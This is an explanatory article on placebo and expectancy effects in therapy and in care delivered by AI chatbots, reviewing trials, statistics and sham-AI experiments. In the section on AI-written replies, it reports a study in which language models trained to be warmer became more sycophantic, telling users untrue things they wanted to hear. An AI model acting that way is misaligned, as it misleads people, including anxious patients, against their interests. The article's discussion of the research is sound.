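# Expectancy and placebo effects when care is delivered by an AI

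## The basic ideas of placebo, expectancy and therapeutic alliance

A placebo is a treatment that lacks any active ingredient for the patient's complaint, such as a sugar pill for back pain. People who take one often get better, partly because they would have got better anyway and partly because they expect to improve. Expectation also adds to the benefit of real treatments, and so does trust in whoever provides them. For most of medical history, human carers inspired both. People now also take their worries to chatbots that run on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and reply in ordinary language.

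A woman with social anxiety, a persistent fear of being watched and judged, might enrol in a ten-week online course. Each week she reads a chapter, does an exercise such as speaking up once in a meeting, and reports how it went. Someone writes back warmly, tells her specifically what she did well, and expresses confidence that people who keep at it improve. After ten weeks, her score on an anxiety questionnaire has fallen by a third. The improvement may have come from the exercises, the hope the replies gave her, or her bond with the person who wrote them. She might also have improved over those ten weeks without the course.

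Researchers cannot settle this from her record alone, because all four things happened at once. To separate their effects, they need to compare groups of patients who get some of the four but not others.

### Placebo response and placebo effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people like her to three groups of 100. The first group takes the real course. The second takes a sham control, a comparison treatment that looks and feels like the real one but lacks its supposed active part. The sham course has the same number of chapters and equally warm replies, but its exercises never bring anyone near a feared situation. The third group gets no treatment until the trial ends. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 100, and higher scores are worse. All the numbers are invented.

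| Group | Average at start | Average after ten weeks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Sham course | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Real course | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The placebo response is any change seen after a placebo, here 12 points. Five of those points would have come anyway, since the untreated group improved by five. The remaining seven are the placebo effect, the part of the response that expectation, learning or the treatment setting caused. The real course beats the sham by eight points, and only those eight belong to the exercises. (The subtraction assumes that the parts simply add up. If exercises work better in hopeful people, some of the eight points depend on hope as well.)

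*The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect* (Benedetti, 2025) lists what can contribute to a placebo response besides psychology: spontaneous recovery, the biases of patients and clinicians, unrecorded treatments, and regression to the mean. Regression to the mean occurs because people tend to enter a trial when their symptom scores are high. A high score partly reflects a bad day, so the next one is likely to be lower even if the person's condition hasn't changed. Only an untreated group can show how much of this occurs. Most clinical trials don't include one because their sponsors want to know whether a drug beats a placebo and have little interest in why the placebo group improved.

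People often confuse the terms "placebo response" and "placebo effect". Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, searched the website of the medical journal BMJ for "placebo effect" and found that 90% of the articles used it for the whole change in a placebo group. Specialists do not fully agree on the terms either. Mitsikostas, Blease and colleagues (2020), in *European Headache Federation recommendations for placebo and nocebo terminology*, report that 12 of 17 panellists backed the distinction, that another expert left the panel over it, and that Irving Kirsch, a psychologist known for his work on expectancy, uses the two terms the opposite way round.

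### Reading an effect size and a confidence interval

A seven-point difference on one questionnaire is hard to compare with a difference on another, because questionnaires use different scales. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026), for example, drew on two questionnaires for social anxiety, one with a maximum of 144 points and the other with a maximum of 68. To compare results across such scales, researchers calculate a standardized effect size by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the invented trial is 14 points, the placebo effect is 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5. Researchers report standardized effect sizes as d, as g (which corrects for small samples) or as SMD (standardized mean difference).

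An effect size of 0.5 is easy to overrate. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a paper on methods for detecting lies, explains that the two groups' scores still overlap by about 80%, and that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that he acknowledged these thresholds were arbitrary. The stakes matter more than these labels, and *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect of only 0.1.

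A before-to-after change within one group is usually larger than a difference between groups, because it includes any change that would have happened over time anyway. *Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions*, a review of 20 meta-analyses, gives "placebo effect" sizes of 1.10 for depression and 1.85 for generalized anxiety disorder. Trials of that kind seldom have an untreated group, so these figures are almost certainly placebo responses rather than placebo effects, and they are not comparable with the 0.5 above.

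Every estimate also depends on which patients happened to enroll. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. With 100 people per group, the 95% interval around the seven-point placebo effect runs from about 3 to 11 points, or 0.2 to 0.8 in standardized units. With 25 people per group, the interval around the same effect would run from about −1 to 15. Researchers would call that result "not statistically significant" because the range includes zero. That would not show that the sham course did nothing, since the data fit an effect of 14 points just as well as an effect of zero.

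The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval means that if researchers ran a great many valid studies and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against the common interpretation that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret such results, and found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians. The interval also accounts for chance but not bias, which matters a good deal for placebo research. If patients exaggerate their improvement to please their doctor, a large trial will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

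### The size of the parts in real trials

Krogsbøll's team pooled 37 trials that compared no treatment, placebo and active treatment, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.36), placebo patients by 0.44 (0.28 to 0.61) and patients on active treatment by 1.01 (0.86 to 1.16). So roughly a quarter of the improvement under active treatment would have happened anyway, a fifth was placebo effect, and a little over half came from the treatment itself.

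For phobias, the closest condition to social anxiety in the set, the figures were 0.39 for no treatment, 0.85 for placebo and 1.15 for active treatment, which would attribute about three quarters of the improvement to time and placebo together. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three small trials with 28 untreated patients between them, and the interval for the untreated group runs from −0.12 to 0.91. Krogsbøll and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled figures also have a problem, because untreated patients know they are untreated. These patients may feel deprived and rate themselves more harshly, while placebo patients may report improvement out of politeness, so some of the measured placebo effect is probably a difference in how patients answer questionnaires.

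The part due to time also varies by condition. Huhn and colleagues studied a Stockholm clinic that offers a course much like the one described above, with online chapters, homework and written feedback from psychologists. They compared the scores of 8,744 patients at sign-up with their scores on the day treatment opened, before they had read any of it. Insomnia had already improved by 0.58 and depression by 0.38. Social anxiety had hardly changed, improving by 0.14 on one questionnaire and worsening by 0.03 on the other.

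Waiting time accounted for only 19% of the improvement in depression and 8% in insomnia. If people had signed up at a low point and then drifted back to normal, those who waited longer should have improved more. In a simulation of such drift, waiting time accounted for at least 60% of the change. Most of the real improvement occurred however short the wait, which suggests other causes. People may overstate their symptoms to get help, answer differently the second time, or feel encouraged by the assessment interview. If the interview does encourage them, some hope is already having an effect before treatment begins, even in a waiting-list group.

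### Expectancy, nocebo effects and kinds of placebo

Expectancy is a patient's belief about how much a treatment will help or harm. Caliskan, Bingel and Kunkel (2024), in *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice*, call it the key psychological determinant of placebo effects. They trace it to patients' own experiences, what they see happen to others and what clinicians tell them. A high price or a brand label can also raise it.

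Negative expectations can also cause harm, which is called a nocebo effect. Nocebo is Latin for "I shall harm", as placebo is for "I shall please". Caliskan and colleagues describe a study of men taking the drug finasteride, in which 43.6% of those whose doctors had warned them of sexual side effects reported such effects, against 15.3% of those who had heard no warning. The gap is large, though part of it may be because the warned men were more ready to notice and mention a problem. Benedetti recounts that in trials of migraine drugs, placebo patients had loss of appetite and memory trouble, typical side effects of anticonvulsants, only when the drug being tested was an anticonvulsant.

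Neither effect requires a placebo, since the men on finasteride were taking a real medicine. The woman on the course may benefit more from the exercises after a confident reply and less after a gloomy one.

Clinicians can give a placebo with or without deceiving the patient. A deceptive placebo is an inert treatment that the clinician presents as active. Most ethicists object to it because it overrides the patient's right to decide on true information, yet in various surveys between 17% and 80% of doctors admitted to having used one at least once. An open-label placebo is an inert treatment that the patient is told is inert, usually with an explanation of how placebos may still help. A sham control in a trial differs from both because participants agree beforehand that they may get the sham, and they do not learn which treatment they had until later.

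A convincing sham is harder to make for a conversation than for a pill. In one trial of hypnotherapy for nausea in children with cancer, which Krogsbøll's team left out of their main analysis, the placebo was a series of talks about the child's daily life. The children who had these talks improved far more than the untreated children, and the reviewers suspected that the talks themselves were reassuring. Testing a chatbot against a merely friendly one poses the same difficulty, because kind attention may itself have an effect.

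### Therapeutic alliance

Part of what those children received may have been what therapists call the therapeutic alliance. The psychologist Edward Bordin described it as the bond between patient and carer, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. *Practitioners' experience of the working alliance in a blended cognitive–behavioural therapy intervention* defines goals as what the patient wants to achieve, tasks as the activities that patient and therapist agree will lead there, and the bond as liking, trust, respect and a sense of shared commitment. For the woman on the course, the goal might be to speak in meetings without dread, the task might be the weekly exercise, and the bond would be whatever makes her look forward to the reply.

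Alliance and expectancy are easy to confuse. She could like and trust the writer of the replies but doubt that any course can help her, or she could expect a lot from a course whose tutor irritates her. In practice each strengthens the other, because encouragement has more effect when it comes from someone she trusts. The three-group trial cannot separate their effects, since the seven points of placebo effect include both. To separate them, researchers would have to vary them independently, for instance by sending all patients equally warm replies but including a confident forecast for only some.

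It is also debatable whether the alliance should count as a placebo effect. Many therapists would say that agreeing on a goal and choosing a suitable task is itself good treatment. Bordin did not limit the idea to therapy, and wrote of a person who seeks change and a "change agent". *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* cites this wording as a reason to think the concept could extend to smartphone apps.

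### When an AI writes the replies

Suppose a language model writes the woman's weekly feedback. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) gives several reasons why this could strengthen both helpful and harmful expectancy effects. Patients may take the model's fluent, confident text for competence, and the text often contains many signs of empathy. The model is also available at any hour and can adapt its tone to each reader more consistently than a tired clinician can. But an authoritative-sounding error can frighten people, and some find the agreeable manner of chatbots false. Blease presents these as plausible arguments and says that direct evidence was still lacking.

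Through training, a developer can change how a model offers hope for every user at once, which has no close parallel in human care. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows how such a change can go wrong. Its instructions for making replies warmer call for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and forbid any change to the facts. The warmer models still became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning that they more often told users what they wanted to hear even when it was untrue or against their interests.

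One question is how much of the woman's improvement comes from the exercises and how much from hope and the bond, and whether hope and the bond last when she knows that a machine wrote the replies. Another is whether it is permissible for a system to raise her hopes on purpose because hope helps, and at what point that becomes manipulation, a word whose definition is disputed. Evidence on the first question does not settle the second, because a baseless forecast of recovery might lower her anxiety score and still be a lie.

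## How expectations change symptoms

A hopeful message can lower a patient's anxiety score only by changing what she feels, notices or does, or how she fills in the questionnaire. Researchers understand these changes best for pain, because they can apply the same heat to the same patch of skin, vary only what the volunteer believes, and ask how much it hurts.

### From a cue to a changed symptom

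The process begins with a cue, and the simplest cues are words. *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* (Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which people expected more from a therapy when its description called it new and scientifically tested, mentioned successful cases, and used jargon.

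Past experience is a stronger cue. In a conditioning experiment, researchers give a real painkiller several times and then secretly swap it for an inert copy, which still relieves some pain. According to *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain*, conditioning produces stronger and longer-lasting placebo effects in healthy volunteers. Caliskan and colleagues cite a medical use of the same learning, in which patients who took a placebo in place of some of their steroid doses relapsed about as often as patients on the full dose.

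People also learn from watching others. Seeing another patient improve, on video or in person, has a larger effect than reading about it, according to *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026), a review of online mental health programmes.

The expectation then alters perception. One account treats what a person feels as a compromise between what the brain predicts and the signal that arrives from the body, with more weight on whichever is more reliable:

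felt pain = w × expected pain + (1 − w) × incoming signal

Suppose a volunteer expects a pain of 30 out of 100 and the signal from the skin corresponds to 60. If the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, the weight on expectation, w, is 0.5 and the felt pain is 45. If the signal is three times as reliable as the expectation, w falls to 0.25 and the felt pain rises to 52.5. Expectation therefore has the most influence when the signal is unreliable.

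Expectation also changes the pain signal itself. The brain can dampen pain signals in the spinal cord before they reach the brain, partly by releasing the body's own opioids. Caliskan and colleagues report that during placebo pain relief, activity rises in the prefrontal cortex and the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that helps control pain, and falls in several regions that respond to pain. In Alzheimer's disease, placebo pain relief weakens as the prefrontal cortex degenerates, which suggests that this region is necessary for the effect.

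Expectation can also change the effect of a strong drug. In one experiment that Caliskan and colleagues describe, volunteers received the opioid remifentanil while researchers heated their skin. Positive expectations doubled the pain relief, and negative ones almost eliminated it.

Expectations also change symptoms more slowly, through attention and behaviour. Someone who expects to improve is more likely to notice a good day and more likely to do the exercises. In a study of anxious patients that Constantino and colleagues cite, those with higher expectations did more of their therapy homework, and doing more homework went with a larger fall in anxiety. Behaviour may matter most for the woman on the social anxiety course. If she believes that speaking up in meetings will help, she will do it more often, and the exercise can then reduce her anxiety.

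In studies of physical effort, perception and behaviour change together. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects Across Symptoms* covers 13 studies in which researchers told people that a treatment would reduce fatigue or improve performance. In seven of them people felt less tired, and in all but one they produced more power or kept going longer. Heart rate and blood lactate mostly stayed the same, so the suggestion probably changed how the effort felt more than it changed the state of the muscles.

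Finally, patients revise their expectations in light of what happens in treatment. *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory* reports on a trial of therapy for health anxiety. At week two, patients treated online found their treatment less credible and expected less from it than patients who met a therapist in person. By week eight the difference was no longer significant, presumably because the online patients were now judging the treatment by their experience of it rather than by their assumptions about online therapy.

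### The same drug, seen and unseen

In an open-hidden experiment, every patient gets the same drug. Some see a clinician give it, while for the others a machine releases it into a drip without any signal. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* explains that patients agree beforehand to receive the drug without being told when.

*Justice for Placebo* describes a study of 42 patients who had just had chest surgery. All received identical morphine infusions. An hour later, those who knew about the morphine were in less pain than those who did not. The researchers then stopped the infusions, again telling only one group. Pain rose faster in the patients who knew, and by the tenth hour 14 of them had asked for more morphine, compared with six in the other group.

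Caliskan and colleagues report similar results for five common painkillers. Patients needed a much higher dose of each drug to get the same relief when it was given secretly. For pain after surgery, the hidden dose had to be 50% larger. Hidden dosing can also reveal drugs that work only through expectation. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* gives the example of CCK antagonists, which many people believed to be painkillers but which did not reduce pain when patients didn't know they were receiving them.

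In *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease*, Colloca, Lopiano and colleagues (2004) interpret the difference between the effects of open and hidden treatment as the placebo component of a real treatment, even though nobody has received a placebo. That seems right, but the difference is not due purely to expectancy. A patient who sees the injection also gets a clinician's attention, and may react to a syringe out of habit.

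Greater certainty of getting a treatment does not always bring more relief. In the experiment reported in *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system*, remifentanil was given both to people who were certain they would get it and to people who thought they had a 50% chance. Both groups reported the same relief. Much of the benefit may come from people thinking they might get help.

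A therapist can hide the purpose of a conversation from a patient, even though the patient knows it is taking place. Tondorf, Kaufmann and colleagues (2017), in *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research*, did this with an online course of expressive writing, in which people write about their thoughts and feelings. They gave healthy participants opposing explanations of what the writing was for. People who did not know that it was a treatment missed part of its long-term benefit. By contrast, *Can verbal suggestions strengthen the effects of a relaxation intervention?* tested a briefer exercise and found that relaxation reduced anxiety for a short while, but positive suggestions added nothing.

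### Escitalopram and a false label

In *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate in the treatment of social anxiety*, Furmark, Wahlstedt and Faria (2025) discuss a trial their group ran in Sweden. For nine weeks, 46 patients with social anxiety took the same dose of escitalopram, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. The psychiatrist told 24 of them the truth about the drug. He told the other 22 that it was an "active placebo", a substance that would cause similar side effects but not relieve their anxiety.

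Half of the correctly informed patients (12 people) improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with 14% of the misled ones (three people). The before-to-after improvement was 2.24 standard deviations in the first group and 1.13 in the second. The gap had appeared by week three and kept growing.

Hjorth, Frick and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 27 participants for *Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment*. The drug blocked its target, the serotonin transporter, equally well in both groups, so the misled patients had not simply skipped their pills. The amount of blocking did not predict who improved. Dopamine transporters became less available in the informed patients and more available in the misled ones, which the researchers think may reflect a greater release of dopamine in hopeful patients. The more a patient's dopamine transporter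 availability dropped, the more their anxiety had improved, but with 27 people, and scans only before and after treatment, it is impossible to say which change came first.

Furmark and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect accounted for about half of the improvement. It may have been less, because the misled patients did not start from neutral expectations. They had volunteered hoping to get better and were then told that their capsules would not help, so some of the gap between the groups may be due to disappointment. The trial had only two of the four groups that a full design would need to cross what patients are told with what they actually take. Patients also knew what they had supposedly taken when they filled in the questionnaire used as the main outcome. Both groups became less anxious while waiting to give a speech, and they did not differ significantly on this measure.

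### How closely expectations track outcomes

In most research on expectancy in psychotherapy, researchers ask patients at the start how much they expect to improve, and later check how much they did. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite the largest synthesis of such studies, covering 81 samples and 12,722 patients, in which the correlation between expectations and improvement was 0.18. Visla (2021) gives the 95% interval as 0.14 to 0.22.

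A correlation of 0.18 means expectations account for about 3% of the variation in outcomes (0.18 squared). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of patients with above-average expectations will have an above-average outcome, compared with 44% of the rest. Expectations are therefore a weak predictor of any one patient's outcome, though the pattern is consistent. Constantino and colleagues describe an earlier synthesis of 46 samples that also found a small link, and its size did not depend on the diagnosis or the type of therapy.

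The link seems to hold online too. Pontén, Jonsjö and colleagues (2023), in *Association between expectations and clinical outcomes in online v. face-to-face therapy*, obtained the individual records of 491 patients from six trials that had randomly assigned people to online or face-to-face therapy. Patients' expectations were nearly identical on average in the two formats, and they predicted outcomes with a coefficient (beta) of 0.27. The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, so the most hopeful patient in a trial would typically end up 27% of the symptom range below the least hopeful one, if both had started equally ill. This coefficient is not a correlation, so it is not comparable with 0.18.

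They found no difference in this link between online and face-to-face therapy. But the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.17 for the difference, so the link could be a good deal stronger or weaker online. Every online patient in these trials also exchanged messages with a human therapist. *Predictors of Response to Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a study of an online treatment for depression with face-to-face guidance, found no link between expectancy and outcome. It measured expectancy with a single question, and nearly everyone who joined was already hopeful.

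We can't conclude from these figures that raising a patient's expectations would make her better. Constantino and colleagues list several traits associated with low expectations, including severe symptoms, general hopelessness, substance use and having more than one disorder. Any of these could make treatment less successful. Or a patient may predict her outcome accurately because she knows how earlier attempts at treatment went. Improvement can also make patients more hopeful. Schaeuffele and colleagues note that expectations measured later in treatment predict outcomes better than those measured at the start, which is consistent with this.

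Researchers can test whether expectancy itself matters only by changing it for some patients and not for others. Very few researchers had done this in psychotherapy when Constantino and colleagues wrote their review. In an early experiment in 1964, interviewers prepared some patients by explaining how therapy works and telling them it would take effect within four months. These patients attended more sessions and improved more than patients without the interview, but it was unclear whether the prediction or the explanation had helped. In a later pilot study, seven depressed patients received therapy with added techniques for raising expectations and seven received therapy alone. The first group improved faster, but the second group had caught up by the end.

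### Raising expectations by machine

Software should make such experiments easier because it can deliver exactly the same words to everyone. In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies*, Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) built a smartphone programme that was meant to be inert. Each day for 20 days, 132 healthy people, most of them students, watched a plain green screen for two minutes or listened to what they were told was a sound too soft for humans to hear.

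The researchers tried two ways of making people believe in the programme. Before it began, some participants read that green light and inaudible tones affect brain regions involved in stress. On five of the days, some took selfies before and after the session, and the app showed them a fake analysis of their faces, which reported that their mood and stress had improved. One group got both, two groups got one each, and a control group got neither. The table gives the median expectancy score in each group, on a scale from 3 to 27.

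| Group | Before the programme | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and false feedback | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Explanation only | 12 | 7 |
| False feedback only | 11 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 8.5 |

Expectations fell in every group, but least in the group that got both messages and the group that got neither. A scientific-sounding promise or flattering feedback on its own was therefore followed by a larger drop than no message at all. Stalujanis and colleagues suspect that the programme was too long and dull and the instructions too weak. The participants were also healthy and had little to gain, which may have mattered. The study reports only what people expected, so it cannot show whether higher expectations would have improved their mood.

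*A virtual experimenter does not increase placebo hypoalgesia* (Horing, Beadle and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that measured a symptom, pain. In it, 54 students held a hand in painfully hot water (47 °C) for five one-minute spells, then did so again after a break. During the break, some received an inert capsule that they believed was a painkiller, and the rest received nothing. The instructions came either from "Dr. Halsey", a life-size animated figure who turned her head to follow the student, or as on-screen text read aloud in the same voice. The researchers expected the figure to strengthen the placebo effect.

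With text, pain fell by 8.0 points out of 100 after the capsule and by 0.6 without it. With Dr. Halsey, it fell by 4.2 points after the capsule and by 6.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the students who took the capsule from Dr. Halsey, those who expected more relief got less. Horing and colleagues suggest that these students may have been disappointed when the pain returned, or may have paid closer attention to it, which would make the signal from the skin more reliable and reduce the effect of expectation.

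The four groups had only nine to 17 members each, and a second measure gave different results. When students rated the pain intensity afterwards from memory, the capsule seemed to help regardless of who or what had delivered the instructions. The experiment does show that a fully automated procedure can produce a placebo effect, and that giving the machine a face does not necessarily increase that effect.

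More lifelike figures may do better. *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations* describes an online experiment in which participants imagined being depressed, heard a recording saying that therapy rarely helps, and then watched videos of an empathetic therapist meant to restore their hopes. The experiment again measured expectations rather than symptoms. Schaeuffele and colleagues propose that mental health programmes could send users automatic feedback, based on their progress, to raise realistic hopes, but they know of no study that has tested this.

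### Why large promises can fail

If hope helps, it might seem that a carer should promise as much as possible. But a promise works only if the patient believes it. Her beliefs change roughly like this:

new expectation = old expectation + k × (new information − old expectation)

Here k is how much she trusts the new information, from 0 to 1. If she expects her anxiety score to fall by 5 points, hears that a fall of 15 is typical, and half believes it (k = 0.5), she will expect a fall of 10. If she hears instead that it will fall by 50, she may dismiss the claim as advertising. In that case k drops almost to 0 and she still expects a fall of about 5, which is less than she would have expected after hearing the smaller promise.

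Schaeuffele and colleagues use the term "cognitive immunization" for protecting an old belief by doubting the source of new evidence or treating the evidence as an exception. People can dismiss results this way as well as promises. For example, a woman who is certain that she bores people may attribute one good conversation to luck. If a patient does believe an exaggerated promise, the results will probably disappoint her, and she may then expect less from the rest of the course of treatment.

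Enthusiasm can also backfire. Constantino and colleagues describe an experiment in which anxious people heard a therapist explain a treatment. Those with high expectations did well only if the therapist was warm and enthusiastic, and those with low expectations only if the therapist was cooler. Perhaps a cheerful manner seemed false to people who doubted that anything would help. However, in a study of group therapy for insomnia, patients with low initial expectations became more hopeful when they found their therapist friendly. A doubtful patient may welcome friendliness but still distrust enthusiasm.

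Schaeuffele and colleagues suggest telling a user who has not improved yet that some people feel no benefit at first, and even get frustrated, but often improve gradually. This is easier to believe than a promise of rapid recovery, and a bad week does not contradict it.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers, most notably Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche, who also worked on the Krogsbøll review, doubt that placebo effects amount to much outside the laboratory. Their paper *Is the Placebo Powerless?* (2001) pooled 114 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. Placebos had no significant effect on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had recovered, or on outcomes that did not depend on the patient's own report. They had a small effect on what patients reported, especially about pain. But that effect was smaller in larger trials, which often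 means that small trials finding little or no effect have gone unpublished.

Their 2010 update, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, covered 202 trials and 60 conditions. The average effect on outcomes measured on a scale was 0.23 standard deviations. For pain it was 0.28, and for nausea 0.25. They concluded that placebos generally have no important clinical effect, though they can influence what patients report. They also concluded that it is hard to distinguish a real change in how patients feel from a biased answer.

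Their critics reply that the average combines conditions that expectation could plausibly help, such as pain, with others that it could hardly help, such as bacterial infection. Many of the patients also knew that they might be getting a placebo, which would have lowered their expectations. The update found larger effects in trials where patients were not told about the placebo and in trials designed to study placebo effects. This supports the critics, although sceptics can answer that researchers looking for a placebo effect may be more likely to introduce bias.

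Another reply is that these trials measure the wrong thing. Finniss (2010) argues that focusing on the inert content of placebos has made their effects harder to understand. Untreated patients in a trial still meet clinicians, answer questions and get attention, so comparing them with placebo patients leaves out much of what the treatment setting contributes. Open-hidden experiments capture more of that contribution. In the morphine study, the difference between open and hidden doses appeared both in patients' ratings and in how many asked for more of the drug.

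Biased answers also cannot easily explain the biological findings, because reporting less pain merely to be polite should not make the brain release opioids. The biological evidence is thinner for anxiety. Furmark and colleagues combined three trials in which 72 people with social anxiety gave a speech in a brain scanner, before and after taking either an antidepressant or a placebo. Among those who improved, activity in parts of the amygdala, a region central to fear, fell by a similar amount with the drug and the placebo. This suggests that the placebo patients who reported feeling better were not just being polite. It does not show that the placebo caused their improvement, because the trials had no untreated group.

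## What changes when people believe an AI is helping them

Only the patient can feel her pain, so sceptics can always suspect that a placebo changed only what she said about it. Performance on a task with right answers, such as a word puzzle, can be checked without relying on what people report. Several groups of researchers have told people that an AI was helping them with a simple task when no AI was involved. They then compared how well people expected to do, how they rated themselves or the system afterwards, and how well they actually did.

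### Tasks with no AI behind them

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. One group read that no system would help them. Another read that software would give them easier words after mistakes and harder words after correct answers. The rest read that an AI would use their webcam to judge their stress from their face and heart rate, then choose words to suit. In fact, everyone got the same 20 words in random order. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the instructions or hardly tried, which left 255 participants.

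People who thought the software was responding to their mistakes had higher expectations than the control group and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story was more impressive but had no clear effect on expectations or self-ratings. Neither story improved puzzle scores. The control group and the group with the mistake-based system both got 71% right, and the webcam group got 68%.

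For a second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 new people and analysed data from 75. Each tried to solve 40 words with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, and afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They had solved about 24 both times, so their forecast was accurate with the AI and too low without it.

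In both experiments, people who expected more also tended to solve more (correlations of 0.25 and 0.28), which the researchers take as a hint that belief can help. This evidence is weak because, as with hopeful patients in therapy, people who expect to do well may already know what they are good at. In the second experiment, people on average also expected more from the AI but did no better with it.

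Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce a nocebo effect by describing an AI negatively to some participants. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. They did this 200 times while an AI supposedly used electrodes on their fingers to adjust the pace to their stress, and 200 times with the AI supposedly switched off. Of the 64 people in the analysis, 31 had read that the system was cutting-edge and improved performance. The other 33 had read that it was unreliable and stressful and made people perform worse.

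The description made hardly any difference. Participants estimated their score before and after the task, and their estimates averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They also did very slightly better with the AI, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. The effect size for speed was 0.12, and practice alone sped people up about three times as much.

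Kloft and colleagues attribute this small gain to belief. But the 27 people who said they had fully believed in the AI gained no more than those who said they had doubted it. This is some evidence against belief as the explanation, unless people who had just learned of the trick exaggerated their earlier doubts.

In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This group still expected to be somewhat faster and better with the AI but, unlike the laboratory participants, did not expect to give more correct answers. Some of the optimism in the laboratory therefore probably came from careless reading. Much of the rest seems to come from a general belief that AI helps, which many participants mentioned when explaining their answers.

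*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, one with "predictive AI", and one with an AI that read signals from a sensor under the left hand. The AI was a sham, and the researchers made it convincing by staging a connection error and asking people to take off their watches. The students expected better performance with AI, giving each AI version about 5.6 out of 7 and the plain mouse 3.6.

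To measure actual performance they used Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing. It gives each click a difficulty in bits:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance to target ÷ width of target)

The students averaged 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the AI versions. This measure combines speed and accuracy. For example, a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 4 bits, so hitting it in 0.8 seconds scores 5 bits per second. The students missed between 8% and 9% of targets with all three versions. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either, though if anything they found the sensor version less usable. Yet in interviews many described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick.

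With 28 people, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but not one as small as 0.12, so its result is compatible with that of the letter experiment. If believing that an AI is helping improves performance on such tasks at all, the improvement is tiny.

### A chatbot described as caring or manipulative

A user's beliefs about a chatbot can affect what they write to it, and therefore how it responds. This can't happen with a sham AI, which does nothing regardless of what people believe about it.

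For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told about a third of the participants that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, a third that it would try to manipulate them, and a third that it had no motives. The chatbot was built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, for 160 people, and the other 150 used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The table gives average ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot, from 1 to 7.

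| Rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Effective at mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Three groups used the same chatbot, but one was given a neutral description of it, one a caring description and one a warning. The group given the caring description rated the chatbot's empathy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did. The warning reduced trust but changed little else, and the differences in general helpfulness could be due to chance.

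One reason may be that few people believed the warning. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* puts the last figure at 24%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the averages in the paper's supplement imply that only 16 of the 160 GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was manipulative, although the researchers had warned 52 of them. Liu told MIT News that a warning may just prompt people to form their own opinion.

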